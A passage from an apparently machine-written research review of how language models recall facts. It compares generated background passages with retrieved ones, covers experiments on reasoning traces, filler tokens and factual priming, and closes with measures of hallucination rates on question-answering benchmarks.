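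Sampling with more randomness produces more varied passages, but also more false ones. To avoid this, Sun, Wang and colleagues had PaLM first write a short "hint" consisting of a page title, section headings and a paragraph number, such as the second paragraph on enforcement in an article about child support. They sampled the hints with randomness, removed duplicates, then had the model write each passage without randomness. PaLM's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 28.70% to 32.20%. But the model needed extra training to connect questions, hints and passages, and the training text came from Wikipedia pages that Google had returned for queries like those in Natural Questions. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the facts again during this training.

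### Writing documents that differ from one another

In *Generate Rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) used a simpler prompt with no examples: "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question." A second prompt then told the model to refer to the passage and answer with just one entity. In the basic form of their method, GenRead, InstructGPT did each step once, without random sampling or voting.

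This is therefore a cleaner test of a single passage's effect. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions and from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA. It also rose on two fact-checking benchmarks, from 77.6% to 80.4% on FEVER and from 59.4% to 65.5% on FM2. The small gain on TriviaQA matches the result for the 530-billion-weight model. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that quiz questions already contain a lot of context, so a passage adds less if the model is strong.

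A problem with asking for more documents is that they tend to repeat each other. For the question of what type of music Mozart composed, the benchmark accepts several answers, including opera, chamber music and classical music. Nine of ten documents sampled from the same prompt mentioned chamber music, and none contained any of the other accepted answers in the exact form required.

Yu and colleagues' solution was to change the worked examples in the prompt for each document:

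1. InstructGPT writes one document for every question in the training set. (A document from a search program also works.)
2. GPT-3 turns each pair of question and document into a list of 12,288 numbers that represents its content. A standard algorithm, K-means, sorts these lists into as many clusters as there are documents to write.
3. For a new question, the program takes five pairs at random from one cluster and puts them in the prompt as examples. The model writes a document, and the program moves on to the next cluster.

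With this method, the ten Mozart documents included three of the accepted answers instead of one. A separate reader model trained on ten documents per question averaged 57.1% over the three benchmarks when the documents came from clustering and 54.9% when they came from repeated sampling. Only about half of this gain came from the clustering itself. When Yu and colleagues drew the examples at random from the whole training set, the reader scored about one point less than with clusters.

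### Generated and retrieved passages with the same reader

Yu and colleagues also gave InstructGPT passages retrieved by BM25 or DPR in place of generated ones. BM25 is an old search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. DPR (dense passage retrieval) represents questions and passages as lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. It was trained on questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows InstructGPT's accuracy in percent.

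| Passage given to InstructGPT | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| From Wikipedia, by BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| From Wikipedia, by DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| From a Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Generated | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

Generated passages led to clearly higher accuracy than retrieved passages on WebQuestions, and to about the same accuracy as Google's results on the other two benchmarks. Passages retrieved by BM25 lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, and those retrieved by DPR lowered it on TriviaQA, so part of the advantage of generated passages was that they avoided the loss of accuracy caused by poorly chosen ones.

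In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used Fusion-in-Decoder as the reader. This model, based on T5, processes each passage separately and then combines the results. They trained a version with 3 billion weights on each benchmark, giving it ten documents per question.

| Ten documents per question | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, from Wikipedia | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 | 55.7 |
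| Google search | 45.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Generated, with clustering | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 | 57.1 |

The reader was most accurate with generated and DPR documents together, scoring on average 5.7 points higher than with DPR documents alone and 4.4 points higher than with generated documents alone. Accuracy also improved when ten generated documents replaced ten of DPR's, with the total unchanged, so the extra text does not explain the gain. The two sources evidently fail on somewhat different questions. They can also contradict each other, and then the reader has to choose between them.

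The limit of ten documents favored the generator, because search programs can easily supply more. Yu and colleagues chose it because of the memory and time needed for training, and because generating text was slow and expensive. An earlier version of Fusion-in-Decoder with 770 million weights had averaged 56.5% with 100 retrieved passages, while a reader of the same size averaged 55.6% with ten generated documents. So even in 2022, retrieval was slightly ahead on average when the reader could take in enough passages, though generated documents led on TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

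Of the InstructGPT models, only the largest wrote documents that scored higher than DPR's. OPT's documents scored 62.1% on TriviaQA, compared with 66.3% for DPR's, and 51.8% on WebQuestions, compared with 50.8%.

RECITE's comparison with retrieval had mixed results. On a sample of Natural Questions, Codex scored 33.20% with the top BM25 passage and 35.84% with its own recitations, while UL2 did better with BM25 (16.31% against 14.16%). The recitation scores again came from a vote over 20 attempts, while the BM25 scores came from a single attempt. Both models scored much higher with a passage that people had marked as containing the answer (49.32% for Codex and 41.02% for UL2), so BM25 and recitation both left most of the possible improvement unrealized.

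Su and colleagues compared their generated passages with passages attached to similar training questions, not with results from a real search. The largest model scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher with one of these existing passages than with one generated passage. They report that voting over generated passages beat voting over several existing ones. That claim is hard to rely on because the scores for the existing passages are identical to those given elsewhere for a single generated passage, which looks like a mistake in the table.

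### Why a generated passage can be easier to use

A retrieved passage was written for another purpose, so it may not answer the question directly. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", DPR's first result was about Greek festivals and mentioned that the ancient Olympic Games were held at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. The passage contains the answer, Olympia, but doesn't say that Zeus was the city's patron. InstructGPT's document begins by stating that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia.

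Yu and colleagues trace this partly to how DPR works. It divides Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words, which can cut off useful context or include irrelevant text. It also converts each passage into numbers before any question arrives, so it can compare the passage with the question only roughly. A language model uses the question as input while generating every word.

The generated text contained an accepted answer more often than the retrieved text. On TriviaQA, the first generated document contained one for 69.6% of questions, compared with 53.2% for the first passage retrieved by DPR. Even on questions where both kinds of document contained an accepted answer, the reader gave more correct answers from the generated documents.

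The same advantage can also be a weakness. A document that opens with "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia" is more or less an answer with some background attached. The model reading it has little to do except copy the answer, and will do so just as easily if the answer is false.

Counting how often documents contain an accepted answer is also a poor measure of whether they are true. One question was about the collection of districts east of the Jordan River, for which the benchmark accepts "Jordan". Several of the generated documents gave the West Bank as the answer, which lies on the other side of the river. All ten documents still counted as successes because they contained the word "Jordan".

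The scoring on Natural Questions, however, was probably unfair to generated text. The accepted answers are phrases copied from Wikipedia, which favors a reader model that copies from Wikipedia passages. For the question of who played Lionel in the series *As Time Goes By*, the list had "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer", so the generated answer "Geoffrey Palmer" was marked wrong. Other accepted answers were out of date. The benchmark gave 2017 as the last time Philadelphia won the Super Bowl, while GenRead answered February 4, 2018, which was correct at the time of the test.

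Yu and colleagues examined 100 of GenRead's answers on Natural Questions. They classed 49 as correct, 22 as real errors, and 29 as problems with the benchmark, either because the right answer depended on the date or because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. DPR's lead of about five points on Natural Questions could therefore be largely due to the scoring.

### Recent events, rare facts and missing sources

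A generated passage can't cover events after the model's training unless the model is trained further, as both Yu and colleagues and Sun, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses this limit to test models with questions about news from two days in November 2025, which they had probably not seen in training. It treats searching as the right response, or abstaining if no search tool is available. Telling a model to write background knowledge first would encourage it to answer instead, and any specific answer could be right only by luck.

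Rare facts cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. One question was who played the judge in *Good Will Hunting*, a small role that went to James P. Flynn. InstructGPT wrote that the actor was Robert Sean Leonard, and added correctly that he is known for the series *House*. The reader model then answered Alan Arkin, which did not match the document. Retrieval also failed on this question, because DPR returned a general passage about the film. A better search could have found Flynn's Wikipedia page, but rereading the generated text would not have corrected the error.

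In the same 100 cases, Yu and colleagues attribute eight wrong answers to hallucination in the generated documents. One of these answers repeated a document's claim that Will Byers dies in the first episode of *Stranger Things*. Yu and colleagues also warn that generated documents vary less than retrieved ones, which could bias answers towards well-known people and things.

Passages written from memory have no source to check, which is easy to overlook because the prompts for GenRead and RECITE both mention Wikipedia. The output looks like an extract from an article, but the article may not contain it or may not exist. Asked to name the physicist behind the uncertainty principle, UL2 wrote in one recitation that Heisenberg published it in 1935 with two assistants, one called "Walther von Braun". Heisenberg is the right answer, but he published the principle in 1927. A user who took the passage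 as supporting evidence would get the right name but also several false details.

Computation is a smaller limitation. Yu and colleagues estimated that writing ten documents took about 3,000 times as much computation per question as retrieving them with DPR. But DPR first has to process all 21 million Wikipedia passages, so on these figures generation took less computation in total for up to about 2,500 questions and more after that.

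### Newer models and better search

Both search and the models that read its results have improved since 2022. *From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) compared GenRead's documents with five retrieval methods. MSS-DPR, a version of DPR with additional training, was the best of the five on most measures. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the passages contained an accepted answer.

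| Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from MSS-DPR | 50.17 | 61.64 | 44.24 |
| 1 generated | 45.76 | 69.41 | 51.03 |
| 10 from MSS-DPR | 77.48 | 79.15 | 71.65 |
| 10 generated | 71.22 | 82.85 | 73.23 |
| 100 from MSS-DPR | 88.14 | 86.58 | 84.55 |

With equal numbers of passages, the generated ones still contained the answer more often on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. But 100 retrieved passages contained it more often than ten generated ones on every benchmark, and current models can read 100 short passages without difficulty. Generating 100 documents might narrow the gap, but probably not by much. When Yu and colleagues generated 20 documents instead of ten, the share of questions whose answer appeared in them rose by only two to four points.

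The documents in this comparison seem to be the ones InstructGPT wrote in 2022, because the scores nearly match those in the original study. A newer generator would presumably do better. The comparison also measures only whether an accepted answer appears somewhere in the text, so it has the weakness that the Jordan River example showed.

Abdallah and colleagues' results suggest that generated passages mostly fill gaps left by a weak search, but still help a little when the search is strong. They mixed generated documents with retrieved ones and had a language model rank them. On Natural Questions, this raised the share of questions with an answer in the top 100 documents from 78.25% to 87.09% for BM25, but only from 88.14% to 91.27% for the stronger MSS-DPR. On WebQuestions, the gains were 8.3 points for BM25 and 2.9 for MSS-DPR.

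The readability of generated passages may also matter less than it did. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents. Once the retrieved parts contained the evidence, giving GPT-5 more of the surrounding text made little or no difference to its accuracy. The experiment didn't involve generated passages, but if a recent model can find the answer in ordinary retrieved text, a passage tailored to the question has less of an advantage.

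Newer models seem to hold a lot of knowledge that a single attempt doesn't bring out. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Qwen models write search queries and then the search results themselves. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts, a Llama model with 8 billion weights reached 87.2% with 1,024 attempts, two and a half times its score with one. On TriviaQA it reached 81.2%, almost the same as the 81.4% reached by a version with 70 billion weights.

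These figures are an upper limit on usable accuracy, because someone who already knows the answer has to pick out the right attempt. With a thousand attempts, a model can also get some short answers right by guessing. Fan and colleagues found that majority voting doesn't reliably select the right answer. The same difficulty caused UL2 to miss a fifth of the TriviaQA questions in 2022.

Fan and colleagues also found that longer thinking did not help the Qwen3 models on these tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that reasoning raises pass@*k* even for large *k*, mostly through better recall. The results may differ because Fan and colleagues compared methods at an equal number of tokens, so a model that thought for longer got fewer attempts.

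Fan and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers and for following the format. They report that these models beat earlier models trained with a real or simulated search engine. They present the method as a way to reduce hallucination, but higher accuracy alone doesn't establish that it does.

It is more practical to use generated passages only for questions that don't need search. *Self-Routing RAG* (2025) trains a model to choose, for each question, between retrieving text and writing out its own knowledge. This did much better than always retrieving on four benchmarks. The result fits the earlier finding that a poor retrieved passage can be worse than none, but the method depends on the model's ability to judge what it knows. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* found that a model's decision to search depends partly on how the question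 is worded, so that decision is an unreliable guide to whether search is needed.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the opposite approach and trained small models to remember as little as possible. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". The models could then answer almost nothing from memory, but they made better use of retrieved text. With passages retrieved by BM25, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 63.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same text with the names left in. It also abstained on 17% of questions, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Such a model would be useless for writing background passages, but when it answers from retrieved ones, it has less false information from training to mix into the answer.

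The early advantage of generated passages over retrieved ones seems real but narrow. It was largest on well-known facts, when few passages were used and the search method often returned irrelevant ones. Better search and reader models that can handle more text have probably removed most of it, at least when a good collection of documents exists. A direct test would repeat the GenRead comparison with a 2026 model as both generator and reader, a current search engine, and the same number of attempts for each method.

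## Controlled experiments on why generated knowledge helps

When background text is added to a question, the model processes more words before it answers, has related facts in its context, and may have enough facts to work out the answer. Comparing accuracy with and without the text can't separate these effects. In 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel published experiments that partly separate them. They used reasoning models because an experimenter can switch off the reasoning trace, or replace it with other text, without changing the weights. The traces contained many recalled facts, and one of the experiments closely resembles a generated knowledge prompt, though neither group set out to test such prompts.

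### Three explanations

One explanation is that writing background text gives the model more computation before it answers. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it processes, so each extra token adds computation that can build on what came before. If this is why background text helps, meaningless filler should help as much as facts of the same length.

Factual priming is the idea that related facts make it easier for a model to recall an answer stored in its weights. Gekhman and colleagues borrow it from a 1975 theory of human memory, in which thinking of one concept partly activates the concepts connected with it. If this is right, related facts should help more than filler, even if none of them reveals the answer. Priming can't help if the weights don't contain the answer.

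The model might also derive the answer from other facts. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model that never stored where Oasis first played could still guess the Boardwalk by recalling that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there that put on early gigs by new bands. If this kind of inference explains the gains, they should also appear for facts the model has not stored and be largest for questions that take several steps.

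All three explanations could be true at once. Priming and inference are hard to tell apart, because a fact that helps the model recall the answer often also narrows down the possible answers.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money. In the storage test, the model received the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and either continued it or answered a question about the bassist's name. In the recall test, it had to name the bassist and the band without the passage. The researchers kept reasoning off during the storage test to make it less likely that a model would work out a fact it had not stored.

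The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%. So most of their errors were on facts they had stored.

Larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall a larger share of the facts they store. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion, but the share that it had stored and could not recall rose to as much as 40% without reasoning and 33% with it.

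Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the unpopular pages, compared with 84.6% from the popular ones. Earlier research mostly attributed errors about obscure topics to missing knowledge. When these models write background text, they at least have stored facts to draw on.

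Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model passes the storage test by succeeding at one of two tasks but must succeed at four out of four to pass the recall test. For 40–50% of the facts that were not known, the larger models failed only the reverse questions. A model that can name Love and Money's bassist, but not the band that Paterson helped to form, therefore counts as failing to recall the fact. When given four choices, most models answered reverse questions about as well as direct ones, so the link between the two names seems to exist in the weights.

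The storage test also, in effect, tests background text. Given about a hundred words of true, relevant text, the models produced facts that they could not produce from the question alone. This is close to the best case for a background passage, because the text is accurate and uses the words in which the model probably learned the fact. A passage that a model writes for itself may contain errors.

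### Recall or inference

To separate recall from inference, Calderon and colleagues took the facts a model did not know with reasoning off and measured how many it knew with reasoning on. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of these facts when the model had stored them, but only about 5–20% when it had not. If the models had mainly derived their answers from other facts, reasoning should have recovered more of the facts they had not stored.

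This favors recall but does not rule out inference because, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it would need to derive it. Part of their case is that each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of deductions. The strongest models have stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, which leaves only about 40 to 110 unstored facts per model, so the lower recovery rate for these models rests on few cases.

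Calderon and colleagues also considered whether reasoning merely makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is occasionally right. They sampled eight answers to each question and estimated how often the model would be right at least once and how often nearly every time. More variety alone could raise only the first figure, but in models trained to reason, reasoning raised both.

The Gemma 3 models were not trained to reason, so Calderon and colleagues asked them to think step by step. With this prompt, three of the models got more questions right at least once but fewer right reliably. GPT-4.1, which also lacked this training, improved a little on both measures. A knowledge prompt also asks an ordinary model to write something before answering. The benefit of writing first may depend on training to reason, although the models also differ in size and other ways.

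### Reasoning switched on and off

Gekhman and colleagues used three models that can run with or without a reasoning trace: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models could not use search.

They sampled 100 answers to each question and used them to estimate pass@*k*. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the standard estimate of the chance that *k* attempts include a right one is

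pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. For example, if 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high values of *k*, the measure shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all, even if it rarely does.

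Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both benchmarks, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@*k* nearly doubled at some values of *k*. To summarize each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues used

Ω = Σ *k* · *g*(*k*) / Σ *k*

where *g*(*k*) is the percentage by which reasoning raises pass@*k*, and the sums run from *k* = 1 to 100. The weighting favors high values of *k*, so Ω mostly measures how far reasoning extends what a model can recall, and says less about the accuracy of a single answer. By this measure, the weaker models gained more.

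If the inference explanation is right, complex questions should gain more. SimpleQA-Verified labels each question by whether it needs reasoning or several steps, and about 90% need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that the complex questions benefited more. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, they could not rule out that reasoning had no benefit on these questions. This is weak evidence on its own because there were few complex questions, but it is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' findings.

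### Meaningless filler

To test the computation explanation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the trace's length. The model then answered as if it had written this text. On SimpleQA-Verified, single-answer accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, it was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% with the filler.

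The model might do better with reasoning switched on for other reasons, such as more training in that mode. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues also tested a single "Let me think." The long filler consistently did better than the single sentence, so length itself made a difference. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out, but it then correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but gave a wrong answer after a single "Let me think."

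On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew with its length up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Filler may account for most of the accuracy that reasoning adds to a single answer. With its real traces, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, both less than two points above its scores with filler. These two scores exclude a few of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. The main evidence that the content of the trace matters is pass@*k* over many attempts, where no amount of filler matched the real traces.

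Filler also helps some other models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested open models on tasks such as "1-fact addition", placing rows of dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. DeepSeek's accuracy on this task rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. Kimi's accuracy on the two-fact version rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 filler tokens. A large Qwen 3 model did not improve on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the computation explanation, since a model can't start computing the answer before it has processed the question.

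Extra computation is much less likely to explain the gains reported in 2021 and 2022. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from filler. In the original test of generated knowledge prompting, random sentences sharply lowered T5's accuracy on one benchmark. Models may have learned to use filler only when developers began training them to write long traces.

Filler could also make a model more willing to answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on more than 58% of questions with reasoning off, and hallucinated more with it on. Gekhman and colleagues used the same model, and their accuracy figures count only right answers, so some of the rise from 20.6% to 26.2% could come from questions the model already could have answered correctly but would have abstained on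 without filler.

### Related facts with the answer removed

The experiment on factual priming is the closest to generated knowledge prompting. Gekhman and colleagues turned each trace from Gemini-2.5-Flash into a short list of facts:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the statements of fact from the trace and left out plans, keywords and comments on the question.
2. Gemini-2.5-Flash removed facts that the question already contained.
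3. Gemini-2.5-Pro removed any statement that gave the answer to the question. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer that the model had chosen, since these could differ.

They then gave the list back to Gemini-2.5-Flash in two ways. In one, they turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt as context, much as in generated knowledge prompting. In the other, they turned reasoning on and replaced the reasoning trace with the list. Each version had a control that used filler of about the same length instead of the list.

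The facts clearly outperformed the filler in both versions and on both benchmarks. With reasoning off, the list of facts still recovered most of the improvement in pass@*k* that full reasoning had produced. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with the much shorter list worked just as well. A short list adds little computation, so the facts themselves must have helped.

In one example, the model had to name the tenth King of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but kept the earlier kings. When the model was given this shortened list and did not reason, it again answered Birendra. When it was given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

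Gekhman and colleagues call this a classic example of priming, but it also involves some inference. The list turns "Who was the tenth king?" into the easier question of who came after the ninth. The model still has to recall Birendra's name, but it no longer has to work out his position. Good generated knowledge may often work like this, by replacing a question the model can't answer with a related one it can.

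The third step kept statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and the traces often listed several candidates. In some cases, the right answer may have been in the text for the model to pick out. Gekhman and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning off and a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still did considerably better than filler. The researchers argue that the stricter filter removes too much, because a passing mention can be a natural part of recall. The stricter filter is still the better test of priming, because the looser one lets the model copy a name.

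Even the stricter filter can't remove clues, since a few facts about a writer's life and other books can identify the writer without the name. The filler used with reasoning off was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context.", which might also affect the answer. But the facts also helped more than the filler used with reasoning on, "Let me think.", so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

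A larger limitation is that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote these facts while reasoning at length. The experiment shows that the facts helped, but not that asking for background knowledge would have produced equally useful ones. Gekhman and colleagues ran the filler and priming tests only on this model because of the cost. They also found that traces with false facts led to wrong answers more often, so priming can also reduce accuracy.

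### Near misses inside the model

If priming works, some wrong answers should be near misses, in which the model almost gives the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for near misses inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can translate a middle layer's output into the words it ranks highest at that point. Ruscio and Thompson took questions on which the model had chosen the wrong first token and checked whether the right one had outranked up to eight other answers of the same type in the middle layers.

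It had done so for 23–43% of the failures, depending on the model and on which of three decoding methods they used. A control trained on random labels gave 10–15%. But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so the true share of near misses is uncertain. (These figures come from a corrected version of the study, after an error had distorted several results in an earlier one.)

Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt layout and incorrectly with another. They copied the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. The result confirms that a model can hold an answer that it gives in response to one prompt but not another, though it doesn't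 test priming, because the layouts added no facts.

Even when a model comes close to producing the right first token, it is often not close to producing the whole answer. When Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the right first token to the level typical of successful answers, the model produced that token in 83–93% of the failures, but the full answer was right in only 31–38%. They had to know the right answer to make this change, so it could not serve as a correction method.

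### Knowledge prompts for models that already reason

A reasoning model often recalls related facts without being asked, so an explicit knowledge prompt may add little. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. It compares eight pairs of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, each with an ordinary version and a reasoning version. It uses three prompts: one for the answer only, one for an answer with an explanation, and one for related facts before the answer.

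One question was what the medical code 57.95 stands for, and the answer is replacing a urinary catheter. The recall prompt told the model to first go through the levels of the coding system, from the chapter to the group of codes around 57 to the code itself. For PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, the prompt told the model to go through related entities. The table shows percentages averaged over the eight pairs. Each result is based on the majority answer from three attempts.

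| Benchmark and type of model | Answer only | With an explanation | Related facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, ordinary | 37.4 | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| PopQA, reasoning | 44.1 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Patent codes, ordinary | 39.5 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| Patent codes, reasoning | 47.5 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| Medical codes, ordinary | 50.2 | 54.5 | 64.0 |
| Medical codes, reasoning | 66.7 | 68.0 | 66.1 |

For the ordinary models, asking for related facts beat asking for an explanation by 4 to 10 points. For the reasoning models, it made almost no difference on PopQA and lowered accuracy by about two points on the medical codes. They gained nearly three points on the patent codes, but this is weak evidence because that test has only 94 questions. Results also varied between individual models. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gained six points on PopQA, while the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model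 lost almost eight on the medical codes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary models already had the knowledge but lacked a good way to reach it. Their results support this, but they are better evidence of which models benefit from a recall prompt than of why. The prompt also produces longer answers, and the experiment had no filler control. On the two multiple-choice sets of codes, recalling the right chapter could also help a model rule out wrong options.

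A less direct comparison had mixed results. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B a few retrieved facts that were deliberately insufficient to answer the question, then compared RECITE, in which the model writes a passage from memory, with the model's own reasoning. On three benchmarks of questions that need several facts, RECITE averaged 30.9% and reasoning 26.1%. On four others, three of which ask for single facts, reasoning led by 39.3% to 37.2%. The experiment compared the two methods as alternatives, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model gains from using both.

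Even a very general request can help a little. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to questions for four reasoning models, and accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose by an average of 0.8 points. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, improved from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. Forcing the three open models to skip their reasoning traces lowered accuracy by an average of 6.9 points, so the models already got nearly all of the benefit of reasoning without the request.

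Ma and Hewitt take the small gain as a sign that models reason less well about facts than about mathematics, which they have already been trained to reason about. The evidence for this difference is weak. The same words slightly lowered three models' mathematics scores but raised GPT-5.2's from 90.4% to 91.6%, a larger gain than it made on either set of factual questions.

### Training recall directly

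Training improves recall more than prompts do. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which was not used in training. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

After training, the traces averaged 107 tokens on TriviaQA, up from 94, but they were not visibly richer in facts. Often they just stated the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

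A model can learn to recall facts better without writing anything first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer directly and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. Asking the untrained models to reason step by step gave smaller and less consistent gains, and a vote over 32 direct answers helped very little.

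Given enough attempts, the models could already produce most of the recovered answers before training. After training, they often did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32, and with 256 attempts the untrained models did nearly as well as the trained ones. This qualifies the claim by Gekhman and colleagues that reasoning unlocks answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. They stopped at 100 attempts, so some of those answers may only have been very unlikely. Yang and colleagues found that trained models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions for which the right answer had not appeared in 128 attempts before training.

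## Tests that count wrong answers apart from refusals

Writing background text can raise accuracy and hallucination at the same time. In an invented example, a model gets 100 questions and may say it doesn't know.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| After writing background | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Accuracy rises by 10 points, but wrong answers rise by 15. The share of attempted answers that are wrong also rises, from 38% (25 of 65) to 44% (40 of 90). If the model's earlier answers stayed the same, it got 10 of the 25 newly attempted questions right.

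Graders for tests such as SimpleQA label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers combine the counts of these labels into different scores, and a model can improve by one score but not by another. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *a* the number of abstentions and *n* the total.

| Measure | Formula | Asked directly | After writing background |
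|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong share of all questions | *i* / *n* | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong share of attempts | *i* / (*c* + *i*) | 38% | 44% |
| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | *i* / (*i* + *a*) | 42% | 80% |
| F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*) | 48% | 53% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *n* | 15 | 10 |

The F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, goes up, but the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, goes down. "Hallucination rate" can refer to more than one of these measures, so readers have to check its denominator.

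*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The benchmark has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software, and its prompt tells models that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. That is about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5.

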